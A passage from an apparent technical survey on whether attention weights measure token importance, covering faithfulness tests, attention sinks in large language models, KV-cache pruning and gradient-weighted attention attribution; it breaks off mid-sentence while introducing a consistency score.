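Deletion also offers a way to score an explanation without comparing it to another method's ranking. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven datasets in which people had marked the evidence for each answer, and defined two scores for how faithful a selection of words is to a model. Let m(x) be the probability that the model gives its predicted class for the text x, and let r be the words that the explanation selects:

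comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

If a classifier is 90% confident in its answer, 30% confident without the selected words and 85% confident with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.6 and sufficiency is 0.05. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. For methods that score every token, DeYoung and colleagues selected the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% in turn and averaged the results.

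The table gives their results for models in which BERT feeds an LSTM with one attention layer on top.

| Dataset | Score | Attention | Gradient | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Comprehensiveness | 0.129 | 0.142 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Film reviews | Sufficiency | 0.097 | 0.112 | 0.093 | 0.330 |
| Fact checking | Comprehensiveness | 0.037 | 0.059 | 0.212 | 0.034 |
| Fact checking | Sufficiency | 0.122 | 0.136 | 0.014 | 0.122 |
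| Reading comprehension | Comprehensiveness | 0.036 | 0.077 | 0.213 | 0.029 |
| Reading comprehension | Sufficiency | 0.052 | 0.064 | −0.079 | 0.081 |
| Commonsense questions | Comprehensiveness | 0.080 | 0.124 | 0.223 | 0.072 |
| Commonsense questions | Sufficiency | 0.217 | 0.226 | 0.143 | 0.224 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Comprehensiveness | 0.105 | 0.180 | 0.437 | 0.081 |
| SNLI sentence pairs | Sufficiency | 0.583 | 0.472 | 0.389 | 0.487 |

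On three of the five datasets, removing the words with the most attention lowered the model's confidence barely more than removing random words did. Gradients scored better than attention on comprehensiveness for all five datasets, but attention scored slightly better on sufficiency for four. Attention also matched the human-marked evidence better than gradients did on four datasets, which fits its reputation for being more plausible than faithful.

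LIME won every comparison, but it had an advantage because it fits its scores to the model's outputs on texts with missing words, which the test also measures. Ju and colleagues objected to such tests for this reason. Removing one token and recording the change in the output is itself an attribution method, so a deletion test partly measures how closely another method resembles deletion.

They showed that how a test removes words can determine which attribution method scores best. Using BERT on film-review sentences, they compared leave-one-out, which deletes a word, with two newer methods: Marg, which averages over likely replacements for the word, and HEDGE, which substitutes padding tokens for other words. When the test deleted words, leave-one-out came first with a score of 0.541, against 0.477 for Marg and 0.466 for HEDGE. Marg came first when the test replaced words with likely alternatives,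 and HEDGE came first when it replaced them with padding.

### Texts unlike the training data

Deletion tests are open to the same objection as deletion scores, that a text with words removed is unlike the training data. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, thought this objection needed a better argument. For a given trained model, removing the words is certainly what changed the output. But the model was never trained to respond to such a text, so its response depends partly on chance factors such as the random seed used in training.

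Their example is a version of BERT trained to judge the sentiment of single words. Replacing the word with a mask token leaves only the mask, which never appeared in the sentiment training. Every importance score then depends on the model's output for an input it learned nothing about. People expect importance scores to reflect what a model learned from data, and these scores largely don't.

Hase and colleagues proposed also training the model on incomplete texts. They added a copy of each training example with most of its tokens removed at random, which lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points. The models then handled missing words much better, and the explanation scores changed substantially. On the fact-checking data, LIME's comprehensiveness fell from 0.34 to 0.22, apparently because part of the original score had reflected the ordinary model's difficulty with incomplete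 texts.

They also ran a simple search that tried random selections of words and kept the best. With the same number of model runs, it beat LIME on sufficiency in nine of ten comparisons. Search may therefore be better than an attribution method for finding the few words that best preserve a prediction.

Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, instead masked the tokens that a method ranked highest, retrained the model on the masked texts, and repeated the process. If the ranking is faithful, accuracy should fall further than it does after masking random tokens. They tested four measures on eight datasets, using LSTMs with attention and the transformer RoBERTa, and found that faithfulness depended on both the model and the task.

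Retraining makes the masked texts familiar, but each round tests a new model rather than the one that needed explaining. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) avoids this by including masked texts when it first adapts the model to a task, so the same model can be used for the whole test. As with the solution of Hase and colleagues, developers can't apply this training to a model already in use.

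### What a low correlation can show

A low correlation between attention and gradients means that the two rank a text's tokens differently, so a developer who wants a gradient ranking can't use attention instead to save compute. This finding matters because people who read heatmaps often assume that any measure of importance would highlight roughly the same words.

The correlation alone can't show whether attention or the other method is wrong, or whether either is. Attention has to do worse than a reasonable standard, and the obvious one is how well other methods agree with each other on the same model and texts. By that standard, the BiLSTM's results on film reviews are evidence against attention, but DistilBERT's are almost no evidence either way. Even for the BiLSTM, the other methods could agree because they share a bias, since several use gradients.

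High agreement would not prove faithfulness either. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) adds agreement between explanation methods to a model's training objective, so a developer can raise or lower it. Two methods that agree after such training might both be faithful, but their agreement is no longer independent evidence that they are.

Rejecting agreement as a test doesn't vindicate attention, because Bastings and Filippova's main objection to attention didn't rely on agreement. Their recommendation to use saliency methods instead is harder to follow than it seemed in 2020, since a developer must still choose a method that measures the right quantity and check it on the model in question.

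## Heavily attended tokens in large language models (2023–2026)

In BERT, many heads gave most of their weight to a separator token whose vector was too short to add much to the head's output. Large language models do much the same with the first token of a text. This began to matter in practice in 2023, when engineers started using attention weights to decide which tokens a model could discard to save memory. If the heavily attended tokens are the important ones, a model that keeps only those should work almost as well as one that keeps every token.

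### Attention sinks

A model that writes one token at a time stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache grows with the text, and a simple way to limit it is to keep only the entries for the most recent tokens. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* that models can break down once the cache drops the first few tokens. They ran Meta's Llama-2-13B on a book of 65,000 tokens and measured perplexity, which is lower when a model gives more probability to the tokens that come next.

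| What the cache holds | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| The latest 1,024 tokens | 5,158.07 |
| The first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020 | 5.40 |
| 4 line breaks in place of the first 4 tokens, and the latest 1,020 | 5.60 |

Replacing the first few tokens with line breaks, which carry no meaning, works almost as well as keeping the originals. Xiao and colleagues used the term "attention sinks" for tokens that receive heavy attention regardless of their meaning. In Llama-2-7B, they saw heads attend heavily to the first token in every layer above the bottom two, whatever that token was. A head's attention weights must sum to one, so some token has to receive weight even when none is relevant. The first token is an easy default to learn because every later position can attend to it.

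With a 2,048-token window, dropping the first four tokens raised perplexity from 14.99 to 460.29 in MPT-7B, but only from 12.12 to 17.90 in Falcon-7B.

In newer models, sinks take up most of the attention. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, report that in a typical prompt to Llama 3.1 405B, almost 80% of the attention falls on the start token, a special token that comes before the text. Their detailed results instead give the share of heads whose average weight on the start token is at least 0.8, which was 46.0% in the 8B model, 73.5% in the 70B model and 78.3% in the 405B model. They used only the first 64 tokens of each text, which inflates the figures somewhat because the earliest positions have few other tokens to attend to. Even so, a heatmap averaged over all the heads of the largest model would show most of the weight on the start token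 and very little on the rest of the sentence.

### How a head adds almost nothing

As in BERT, a head in a large language model can add almost nothing by attending to a token with a very short value vector. Guo, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Attention Score is not All You Need for Token Importance Indicator*, found this pattern in Llama-2-7B-chat. In most heads from layer 3 upwards, two tokens had very large attention weights and value vectors of near-zero length. One was the start token, and the other was often the first full stop or line break.

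Barbero and colleagues examined a first-layer head in Google's Gemma 7B that attends strongly to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and to the start token otherwise. Of the value vectors they plotted for this head, the apostrophe's was the longest and the start token's was the shortest. A heatmap of the head's attention weights shows a dark cell in both cases, but only attending to the apostrophe changes the vector at the current position much.

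Barbero and colleagues argue that large models need this option because attention mixes vectors, and many layers of mixing over a long text would make the vectors at different positions too similar. To test this, they changed "greatest" to "best" in a passage about Shakespeare and tracked the effect through Gemma 7B. The change spread much further when they removed the start token. This fits their argument, although removing the start token may also disrupt the model in other ways. They also trained small models on texts of different lengths. Sinks were almost absent in models trained on 128-token texts and much more common in those trained on longer texts, which is also consistent with their argument.

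### A limit on one token's influence

The mathematical part of their argument concerns the gradient norm ‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖, the measure of sensitivity that Brunner and colleagues had used in BERT. For a model with L layers, Barbero and colleagues derived an upper bound:

‖∂eⱼ/∂xᵢ‖ ≤ Cᴸ · Σ a_L · … · a₂ · a₁

The sum runs over every path from token i to position j, with one step per layer. Each factor a is the attention weight between the two positions on that step, summed over all heads, plus 1 for the residual connection if the path stays at the same position. The constant C bounds how much any layer can magnify a change. Apart from C, the calculation closely resembles attention rollout, but it adds the heads instead of averaging them and doesn't rescale the rows to sum to 1.

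The bound shows how a sink could slow mixing. Suppose a head divides its weight equally among ten tokens, 0.1 each. If the start token gets 0.8 instead, the other nine share 0.2, or about 0.022 each. The maximum effect that a change in one of those nine can have through this head then falls by more than three quarters.

Ranking tokens by these products would not rank them by importance, because the products are only upper limits on sensitivity. A token with a limit of 5 could have a sensitivity of 0.1, while one with a limit of 2 could have a sensitivity of 1.9. The limit is also very loose, because the same C applies to every layer. If C were 2, the factor for the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B would be 2¹²⁶, or about 10³⁸. Even an exact sensitivity would not measure a token's contribution. Paths to the start token have large products because it receives so much attention, but its short value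 vectors add little.

The derivation also leaves out changes in the attention weights. To keep the result readable, Barbero and colleagues assume that queries and keys don't depend on the vectors that change. In a real transformer they do, so changing a token also changes how much attention weight it receives from the others. In the three-token example, this effect is the slope through the softmax score, α(u − y). The true sensitivity can therefore exceed the stated limit. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, traces such bounds to research on graph neural networks, where people almost never use them directly because they are impractical at scale.

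### Why deleting an uninformative token matters

The start token can't carry information about a prompt because it can attend only to itself, which makes its vectors the same for every prompt (Zhu, Zare Zade and colleagues, 2026, *BOS Summary*). In GPT-2, the heavy attention on the first token, known as an attention sink, hardly depends on which token it is. Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel (2026), in *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2*, set the first token's token embedding to zero, and the average attention weight on it fell only from 0.563 to 0.561. When they instead gave it the second token's position signal, the weight fell to 0.017.

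Removing the start token can make a model's predictions much worse. Barbero and colleagues trained a small model on texts that all began with a start token. When they left the token out after training, the attention sink disappeared and the model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, rose from 2.69 to 7.56. A model trained without a fixed start token used whatever token came first as a sink, and its loss was 2.70.

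A token without content can matter so much because its weight leaves less weight for the other tokens' values, as the full stop's did in the three-token example. If the start token has a weight of 0.9 and a value of zero, deleting it makes the head's output ten times as large. The table shows this calculation for a head with three tokens, single-number values and an output of 0.52.

| Token | Weight | Value | Contribution | Output after deleting the token | Deletion score |
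|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start token | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 5.20 | −4.68 |
| Second token | 0.06 | 6 | 0.36 | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Third token | 0.04 | 4 | 0.16 | 0.375 | 0.145 |

Deleting the start token has by far the largest effect, even though the token contributes nothing. In Llama 3.1 405B, deleting it would change most heads in a similar way at once, and later layers would receive vectors unlike any from training.

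The start token is not informative, but deleting it harms the model's predictions. In the line-break experiment, deleting the first few tokens gave a perplexity of 5,158, while replacing them with line breaks gave 5.60. The replacement tokens can take over the attention weight, so that the attention head still adds little to the output. Scoring a prompt's tokens by removing them would therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the first few, depending on whether they were deleted or replaced.

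### Whether sinks carry information

*Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, defines a sink as a token that receives a large attention weight but makes a limited contribution. The definition therefore assumes that the weight overstates the token's importance, though researchers still disagree about how limited the contribution is. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes two interpretations of a sink, as an empty position that a head uses when no token is worth attending to, or as a place where the model stores information to retrieve later.

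The second reading can't apply to a start token that attends only to itself, but it could apply to a later sink, such as the first full stop, whose vector may contain information from the words before it.

Yoo, Jang and Chung (2026), in *On the Nature of Attention Sink that Shapes Decoding Strategy in Omni-LLMs*, argue that sinks are not inert in models that process video, audio and text together. Among six heads in Qwen2.5-Omni that attend mainly to a sink, removing one raised the score on a test by 1.36% and removing another lowered it by 3.91%. This shows that the heads affect the model's performance, but the effect may not come from their attention to the sink. The apostrophe head in Gemma, for example, also attends to the start token most of the time, and removing it would take away its effect on the few occasions when it does something else.

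Yoo and colleagues also erased the largest coordinate of the sink's key, which nearly eliminated attention to the sink. Accuracy fell from 65.8% to 61.3% on one video test, and from 51.7% to 37.8% on another test with a different model. Accuracy would also fall if the sink held no information, because the heads would no longer have a way to add nothing to the output.

The more distinctive idea is that the sink's value vector acts as a shared bias. The vector is short but not zero, and most positions attend to the sink, so the model adds roughly the same vector almost everywhere. Turning the outputs of heads towards this vector raised three test scores by 0.3 to 0.7 points. The gains are small, but the idea is plausible. It is also compatible with a start token that carries no information about the input, because a constant can be useful to a computation without depending on the prompt.

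Zhu and colleagues showed that the start token can carry information if it can attend to the whole prompt. They allowed this in a single layer and left all other attention patterns unchanged. In each of four models, average accuracy across four tests with images and text was 1.2 to 1.7 percentage points higher than with ordinary step-by-step prompting, though the standard deviations were about as large as the gains. After the change, the start token received less attention, and the prompt's words and images received more.

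Some language models do not depend on their sinks. Diffusion language models start from masked text and fill it in over several steps, and every position can attend to every other. Their sinks move from step to step, and *Sink-Aware Pruning for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites findings that masking the main ones causes only minor losses. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) found that these moving sinks also have the smallest norm of any token. A token can therefore have a small norm and receive a large attention weight without being indispensable.

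### Designs that reduce sinks

If heads use sinks because their weights must sum to 1, a model could offer them another way to add nothing. One way is to put an extra term in the denominator of the softmax:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / (exp(b) + Σⱼ exp(sⱼ))

When all the scores are low, exp(b) dominates and every weight is close to zero. Xiao and colleagues fixed b at 0 in a 160-million-parameter model, but the model still needed its first tokens. Its perplexity was 29,214 without them, 19.90 with one and 18.01 with four. A model trained with a dedicated sink token at the start of every text reached 18.01 with that token alone. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, learn a value of b for each head, according to MIT HAN Lab's *How Attention Sinks Keep Language Models Stable*.

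Gated attention keeps the softmax but multiplies the head's output by a gate, which is one or more numbers computed from the input. A gate near zero makes that output close to zero whatever the attention weights are, which removes the reason for a sink. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* describes how Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, combines gating with a replacement for softmax attention. Of its 93 layers, 24 use gated attention over the whole text, and the other 69 use linear attention, which keeps a running state of fixed size instead of comparing each query with every stored key.

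These designs should make heatmaps less cluttered, but they don't make the weights easier to interpret as importance. An extra term in the denominator lets a head's weights sum to nearly zero, so a heatmap that rescales each row would exaggerate them. A gate can cut a head's output to zero even when the head gives a content word a weight of 0.9. Interpreting Kimi K3's weights would therefore also require the gate values, and three quarters of its layers have no softmax weights.

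No single fix works for every model. Ran-Milo and colleagues traced the attention sink in GPT-2 to three interacting parts: a constant added to the queries, the first feed-forward network's treatment of the position signal, and the matrix that produces the keys. Disrupting any of them weakened the sink. Other architectures lack each of these parts and still develop sinks, so their sinks must arise in other ways.

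### Discarding the least attended tokens

Pruning the KV cache tests the link between attention and importance on a large scale. A pruning method usually decides separately for each head which keys and values to keep, so it tests whether a weight shows the importance of a stored vector rather than of a word. Serrano and Smith had applied the same modest standard to classifiers. Some methods state the assumption openly, such as *R-KV* (2025), which relies on "the intuition that tokens receiving higher attention contribute more to decoding".

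*H2O* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) scores each token by the sum of the attention it has received so far. When the cache is full, it discards the token with the lowest sum, but always keeps the most recent tokens. The table shows accuracy on four multiple-choice tests for OPT-30B, another model from Meta, with the cache limited to 20% of its full size.

| What the cache holds | COPA | OpenBookQA | PiQA | Winogrande |
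|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 85.0 | 43.2 | 78.5 | 70.2 |
| Recent tokens only | 48.0 | 25.2 | 55.8 | 49.2 |
| Recent and heavily attended tokens | 84.0 | 43.0 | 78.5 | 69.1 |

Keeping the heavily attended tokens preserved nearly all of the accuracy, while keeping only recent tokens reduced it to near chance. But this comparison makes attention look like a better measure of token importance than it is. A cache of only recent tokens loses the attention sinks, and that loss alone can severely degrade a model, while a method that keeps heavily attended tokens will almost always keep the sinks.

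Guo and colleagues used a fairer baseline, a cache that holds the first 20 tokens and the most recent ones. With Llama-2-7B-chat and half of the full cache, this baseline averaged 30.0 over 16 long-text tasks, compared with 31.8 for H2O and 32.7 for the full cache. Accumulated attention therefore identifies useful tokens beyond the sinks, but its advantage is much smaller than the first comparison suggests.

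Accumulated attention also favours early tokens, because more later positions can attend to them. Many newer methods count only the attention from the last few queries. *Beyond Mean Attention* (2026) reports that when cache space is tight, two of these methods, SnapKV and PyramidKV, still fill the cache with tokens from one prominent passage and discard evidence from elsewhere, even though a token that merits a high score may add little to those already kept.

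### Adding the value vectors

Guo and colleagues objected that such scores ignore the value vectors that the attention weights multiply. They multiplied each token's attention score by the length of its value vector (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). The table shows the effect on the same 16 tasks. Scissorhands adds up attention over a recent window, which was 400 tokens in their tests.

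| Score used for pruning | Average, attention only | Average, attention × value length | Tasks improved |
|---|---|---|---|
| H2O | 31.8 | 32.2 | 12 of 16 |
| Scissorhands | 31.7 | 32.4 | 13 of 16 |

The gains are small but fairly consistent, and a second model, Vicuna, improved on 12 and 14 tasks. However, part of the improvement may come from a rule that always keeps the first 20 tokens (40 in Vicuna), which Guo and colleagues did not add to the attention-only methods. They added the rule because multiplying by the value length gives sinks a score near zero, and discarding sinks would damage the model.

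The need for this rule reflects the difference between contribution and deletion. Attention times value length estimates what a token contributes, but pruning deletes it. Several methods from 2026 therefore score the deletion itself, among them the one in *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026). *DropKV* (2026) adds up the following quantity over recent queries:

(αᵢ / (1 − αᵢ))² · ‖o − vᵢ‖²

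Here o is the head's output, and the quantity is the square of the deletion score. In the example with a start token, that token scores far higher than the other two tokens, so the method would keep the sink without a special rule.

In *When Does Value-Aware KV Eviction Help?*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) changed only the score in SnapKV. Their new score also uses the value vectors, to estimate how much the output would change if a block of tokens were removed. They compared the two versions in 96 combinations of task, model and cache size. The new score helped in 72.6% of the cases where SnapKV had done worse than the full cache, but in only 32.4% of the others. Some of this gap could be chance, since an unusually bad result tends to improve after any change. But most of the benefit vanished when they removed the value term, so the values seem to matter.

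In *KVCompose* (2025), scoring tokens by attention alone proved "a reliable and simple approach" for its way of pruning, even though the lengths of value vectors varied up to about 100-fold. *SelKV* (2026), by contrast, calls attention weight alone "an incomplete proxy". *Global Importance Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) reports that PPR, a score based on more than the attention a token has received directly, better predicted which tokens later positions would attend to, and that pruning with it changed the model's output less.

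*EpiKV* (2026) notes that fast implementations such as FlashAttention avoid forming the attention matrix, so methods that need the weights have to run on slower or specially written code.

### Discarding tokens at random

The strongest challenge to scoring tokens came from *Random Attention* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, September 2026), which studied reasoning models. These models may write more than 10,000 tokens of working to answer a short question. The method keeps the whole prompt and discards tokens at random from the rest of the cache, separately in each attention head. Across four models and six tasks in mathematics, science and programming, it matched the best scoring method overall. It also produced 32% to 43% more tokens per second because it computes no scores.

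They then gave other methods the same protection for the prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MATH500, a set of math problems, with the cache at about a quarter of its usual size. SnapKV scores tokens by recent attention, R-KV combines attention with a penalty for redundancy, and VaSE combines attention with the spread of the entries in each value vector.

| Method | Qwen3-4B, as designed | Qwen3-4B, prompt kept | Phi-4-reasoning, as designed | Phi-4-reasoning, prompt kept |
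|---|---|---|---|---|
| SnapKV | 70.3 | 82.9 | 84.4 | 88.9 |
| R-KV | 81.0 | 81.2 | 90.9 | 90.2 |
| VaSE | 80.9 | 81.2 | 85.3 | 89.5 |
| Most recent tokens | 24.6 | 84.3 | 66.5 | 88.4 |
| Random tokens | 45.9 | 87.4 | 75.9 | 91.0 |
| Full cache | 93.9 | – | 92.2 | – |

Every score beats random choice by a wide margin without the prompt rule, but random choice does best when the rule is applied. Most of the scores' advantage came from keeping more of the question, so the wide margin does not prove that attention identifies important tokens. SnapKV, which relies on attention alone, kept the least of the question.

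Wang and colleagues attribute the result to redundancy. A reasoning model keeps restating what it still needs, and every head stores its own copy of each token. When they planted a fact in the text, the model almost always retrieved it if several heads still held it, but almost never if only one did. This resembles the review that contains both "terrible" and "awful", where deleting either word changes little. Most tokens in the model's reasoning matter little individually, so ranking them by importance reveals little.

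These results don't extend to every use of a KV cache. When a prompt is a long document, a method can't keep every token and has to choose among them. Even in programming tasks, where prompts averaged 557 tokens, the scoring method TriAttention beat random choice on the largest model, by 83.4% to 80.6%. Wang and colleagues also expect scoring tokens to help when the model's reasoning states a fact only once, though they found this to be rare.

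## Attention as one ingredient of attribution methods (2021–2026)

Some pruning methods multiply each attention weight by the length of a value vector, but this still gives a token the same score for every output the model could give. Other researchers estimated how much each token contributed to one particular output by combining attention weights with gradients, relevance scores or the measured effects of deletions, which determine how much each weight counts.

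### Multiplying each weight by its gradient

Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, proposed a rule that works on any transformer. The user picks an output y, such as a classifier's score for "positive". For every attention matrix A, the method computes ∇A, the slope of y with respect to each weight in the matrix. It then combines the heads of a layer:

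Ā = mean over heads of (∇A ⊙ A)⁺

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and ⁺ replaces negative numbers with zero. A second matrix, R, records how much of each input token has reached each position. It starts as the identity matrix, because before the first layer each position holds only its own token. Each layer then updates it:

R ← R + Ā · R

The matrix product traces a layer's scores back to the input, and adding the previous R accounts for the residual connection. After the last layer, the row of R for the classification token gives one score per input token. For two layers, R is (I + Ā₂)(I + Ā₁), which has the same form as attention rollout but uses Ā in place of the plain average of the heads.

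The gradient makes the explanation specific to one output and gives each token's contribution a sign. In the three-token example, the weights of "not", "good" and the full stop are (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and their values are (−4, 2, 0.1). If each weight can change independently, the slope of the "positive" score with respect to a weight is the token's value. Multiplying each weight by its slope (∇A ⊙ A) therefore gives (−0.8, 0.6, 0.05), the same contributions as when the weights are held fixed. Setting the negative number to zero leaves (0, 0.6, 0.05) as the explanation of "positive". For "negative", the signs flip and the explanation is (0.8, 0, 0).

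Gradient×attention is therefore gradient×input with the attention weight as the input, and it estimates a contribution rather than a sensitivity. Serrano and Smith had used a similar product in 2019 to rank vectors. In a deep model, the gradient also reflects everything between that weight and the output, including the value vectors, the feed-forward networks and the later layers. The steps before the weight's layer are treated more roughly, because the matrix product traces them only through attention and the residual connection.

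The rule uses the sign, but the final scores don't show it. A heatmap for "positive" can't show that "not" lowered the score, because "not" gets zero. Discarding negative numbers before averaging also prevents heads from cancelling each other. If a token contributes 0.6 through one head and −0.6 through another, the effects cancel in the model to a first approximation, but the rule averages 0.6 and 0 and gives the token 0.3.

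The same approach applies to models that process two kinds of input. Chefer and colleagues keep a separate matrix for each pairing, such as text attending to text or text attending to image regions. In an object detector, the row for a detected object gives each image region's relevance to that object.

### Passing relevance through attention

The 2021 rule simplifies one from *Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* by Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2020). The earlier rule multiplies the gradient by a relevance score for each attention weight instead of by the weight itself. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) computes these scores, starting from the chosen class.

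Transformers cause two problems for LRP. First, attention multiplies weights by values, and the usual rule assigns the full relevance of the product to each factor, so the total doubles at every attention step. Second, the residual connection adds two vectors that may nearly cancel. If it adds 101 and −100 to get 1, a relevance of 1 splits into 101 and −100. These shares still add up to 1, but they are very large and can grow further in the next layer. Chefer and colleagues rescaled the shares at both kinds of step, which keeps the total constant and limits how large the sum for either input can get.

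They also criticised rollout for highlighting irrelevant tokens, which it does because it can't tell evidence for a decision from evidence against it. They reported that their method clearly outperformed existing methods on image classifiers and on one text task. That task was to find the passage people had marked as the reason for a label, so the text result is evidence of plausibility. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026), a review of visual explanation methods, also reports that the method beats attention-only baselines.

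### How much the gradient helps

Grad-SAM, which Oren Barkan and colleagues published in 2021, multiplies each attention weight by its gradient after setting negative gradients to zero. Since attention weights are never negative, this gives the same numbers as (∇A ⊙ A)⁺. However, Grad-SAM adds up the scores from all layers, while the rule with R multiplies them across layers.

*Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) compares several such scores on BERT classifiers. It measures comprehensiveness (higher is better) and sufficiency (lower is better) for the top 10%, 20% and 50% of tokens.

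| Score | Film-review sentences, comp. | Film-review sentences, suff. | Full film reviews, comp. | Full film reviews, suff. | News topics, comp. | News topics, suff. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.279 | 0.039 | 0.302 | 0.020 | 0.296 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.221 | 0.133 | 0.237 | 0.087 | 0.208 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.152 | 0.191 | 0.115 | 0.229 | 0.086 | 0.201 |
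| Gradient×attention from the classification token | 0.227 | 0.153 | 0.236 | 0.208 | 0.144 | 0.170 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.149 | 0.178 | 0.179 | 0.163 | 0.160 |

The second and fourth rows differ only in whether they use the gradient, which raised comprehensiveness by 66% to 77%. With the gradient, attention from the classification token came close to SHAP on most of these measures, and it takes one forward and one backward pass. The choice of query position mattered about as much as the gradient. Grad-SAM also uses the gradient, but it includes attention from every position, and it did little better than raw attention from the classification token, the one position that feeds the classifier.

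### Attention inside Shapley values and concept scores

Eggen and colleagues presented the method in the fourth row as a Shapley value. The players are the tokens, and the payoff of a group is the sum of its members' gradient×attention scores. The Shapley formula then just returns each token's original score, as they acknowledge. The same happens with the repaired versions of attention flow. The good results come from the gradient and the choice of query position, not from the game theory.

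They also tried two games that count attention between pairs of tokens. In one, each pair adds only the larger of its two scores, so the payoff is no longer a simple sum and the Shapley calculation is no longer trivial. An exact calculation was feasible only for sentences of up to 15 tokens. On those sentences, this game scored 0.172 for comprehensiveness, against 0.209 for the simple version and 0.216 for SHAP.

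Their other proposal adds attention to concept activation vectors, a global explanation method that Been Kim and colleagues introduced. The method tests whether a classifier uses a concept such as stripes. The user trains a linear classifier to separate the model's internal vectors for striped images from those for other images. This gives a direction in the model's vector space that represents "striped". The slope of the "zebra" score along that direction measures the model's sensitivity to the concept, and the result is the share of zebra images for which the slope is positive.

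Eggen and colleagues computed this slope for each patch of an image and multiplied it by the classification token's attention to that patch. They had noticed that in deeper layers the slopes become similar across patches while the attention becomes more concentrated, so attention can add the detail about location that the slopes lack. The concept most closely tied to a class usually scored highest in the deeper layers. But the heatmaps were inconsistent. In one photograph of a dalmatian the spotted areas had positive scores, while in another, at the same layer, some of them had negative scores. Eggen and colleagues concede that neither their score nor the original can be treated as the ground truth, so there is no evidence yet that the attention weights make the concept scores more accurate.

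### Grad-ELLM

Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, adapted gradient×attention to models that write one token at a time. Their method, Grad-ELLM, explains the score l that the model gives to the next token. If o is the output of an attention step at the current position, the score of input token i in that layer is

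Hᵢ = (Σ_c w_c λᵢ vᵢ_c)⁺, with w_c = ∂l/∂o_c

where c runs over the entries of the vectors, vᵢ is the token's value vector and λᵢ is its weight. By the chain rule, Σ_c w_c vᵢ_c is the slope of l with respect to λᵢ, so this is the same product as before. The method adds the results from several layers.

For λᵢ, Grad-ELLM uses the scores before the softmax, rescaled so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest 1, instead of the model's own attention weights. For scores of 10, 5 and 0, the softmax gives the second token a weight of less than 1%, while the rescaled weight is 0.5. Huang and Chan wanted denser heatmaps that also show tokens similar to the most attended one. But this means a token with almost no attention weight can get a substantial score. In a test that deleted tokens in order of their scores, the softmax weights worked better than the rescaled ones on Llama-3.1-8B (0.284 against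 0.269, where higher is better) and about equally well on Mistral-7B.

Huang and Chan had to fix an existing test before comparing Grad-ELLM with other methods. The test uses each token's score as the probability of keeping or blanking out that token, then measures how far the model's next-token distribution moves. A method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text, whether or not it ranks the tokens well. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average, while most gradient methods kept about 20, and the random scores did better than every method except Grad-ELLM on the sufficiency version of the test. Huang and Chan therefore raised each method's scores to the power that made their average equal to a chosen π. They varied π from 0.05 to 0.95 and reported the area under the resulting curve.

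Their comprehensiveness metric, π-Soft-NC, measures how much the output changes when the model loses the high-scoring tokens. Grad-ELLM had the best average over five datasets for both models, by 0.919 to 0.887 on one and by 0.520 to 0.517 on the other. The larger lead comes from a single dataset of yes/no questions. Without it, Grad-ELLM would average 0.55 on that model and raw attention 0.57. For each dataset and model, Huang and Chan also chose the number of layers that scored best on the same kind of test, which gave Grad-ELLM an advantage over methods run with default settings.

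The second measure, π-Soft-NS, measures how well the high-scoring tokens preserve the output. No method was clearly best on it. Only gradient×input was in the top three for both models, and Grad-ELLM scored below raw attention on both. The table shows the averages for a larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. Higher is better in both columns.

| Method | π-Soft-NC | π-Soft-NS |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 0.420 | 0.593 |
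| Attention in the last layer | 0.416 | 0.619 |
| Gradient norm | 0.385 | 0.603 |
| Random | 0.377 | 0.510 |
| Gradient×input | 0.372 | 0.595 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.366 | 0.601 |

Here the gradient improved on raw attention by only 0.004 on one measure and did worse on the other. Random scores beat two established methods on the first measure. In the tests on the smaller models, most methods beat random scores only when π was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan leave open whether the methods misrank the most important tokens or the models need most of the text to do these tasks at all.

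Grad-ELLM took 0.32 seconds to explain a film review on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 6.45 seconds for integrated gradients and 45.2 seconds for a method that blanks out one token at a time.

### Consistency across layers

A gradient requires a backward pass, which uses a lot of memory in a large model. Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, tried to do without one. Their Multi-Layer Attention Consistency Score, or MACS, looks at the attention that the current position pays to each input token, takes the largest weight from any head in each layer, and multiplies the results:

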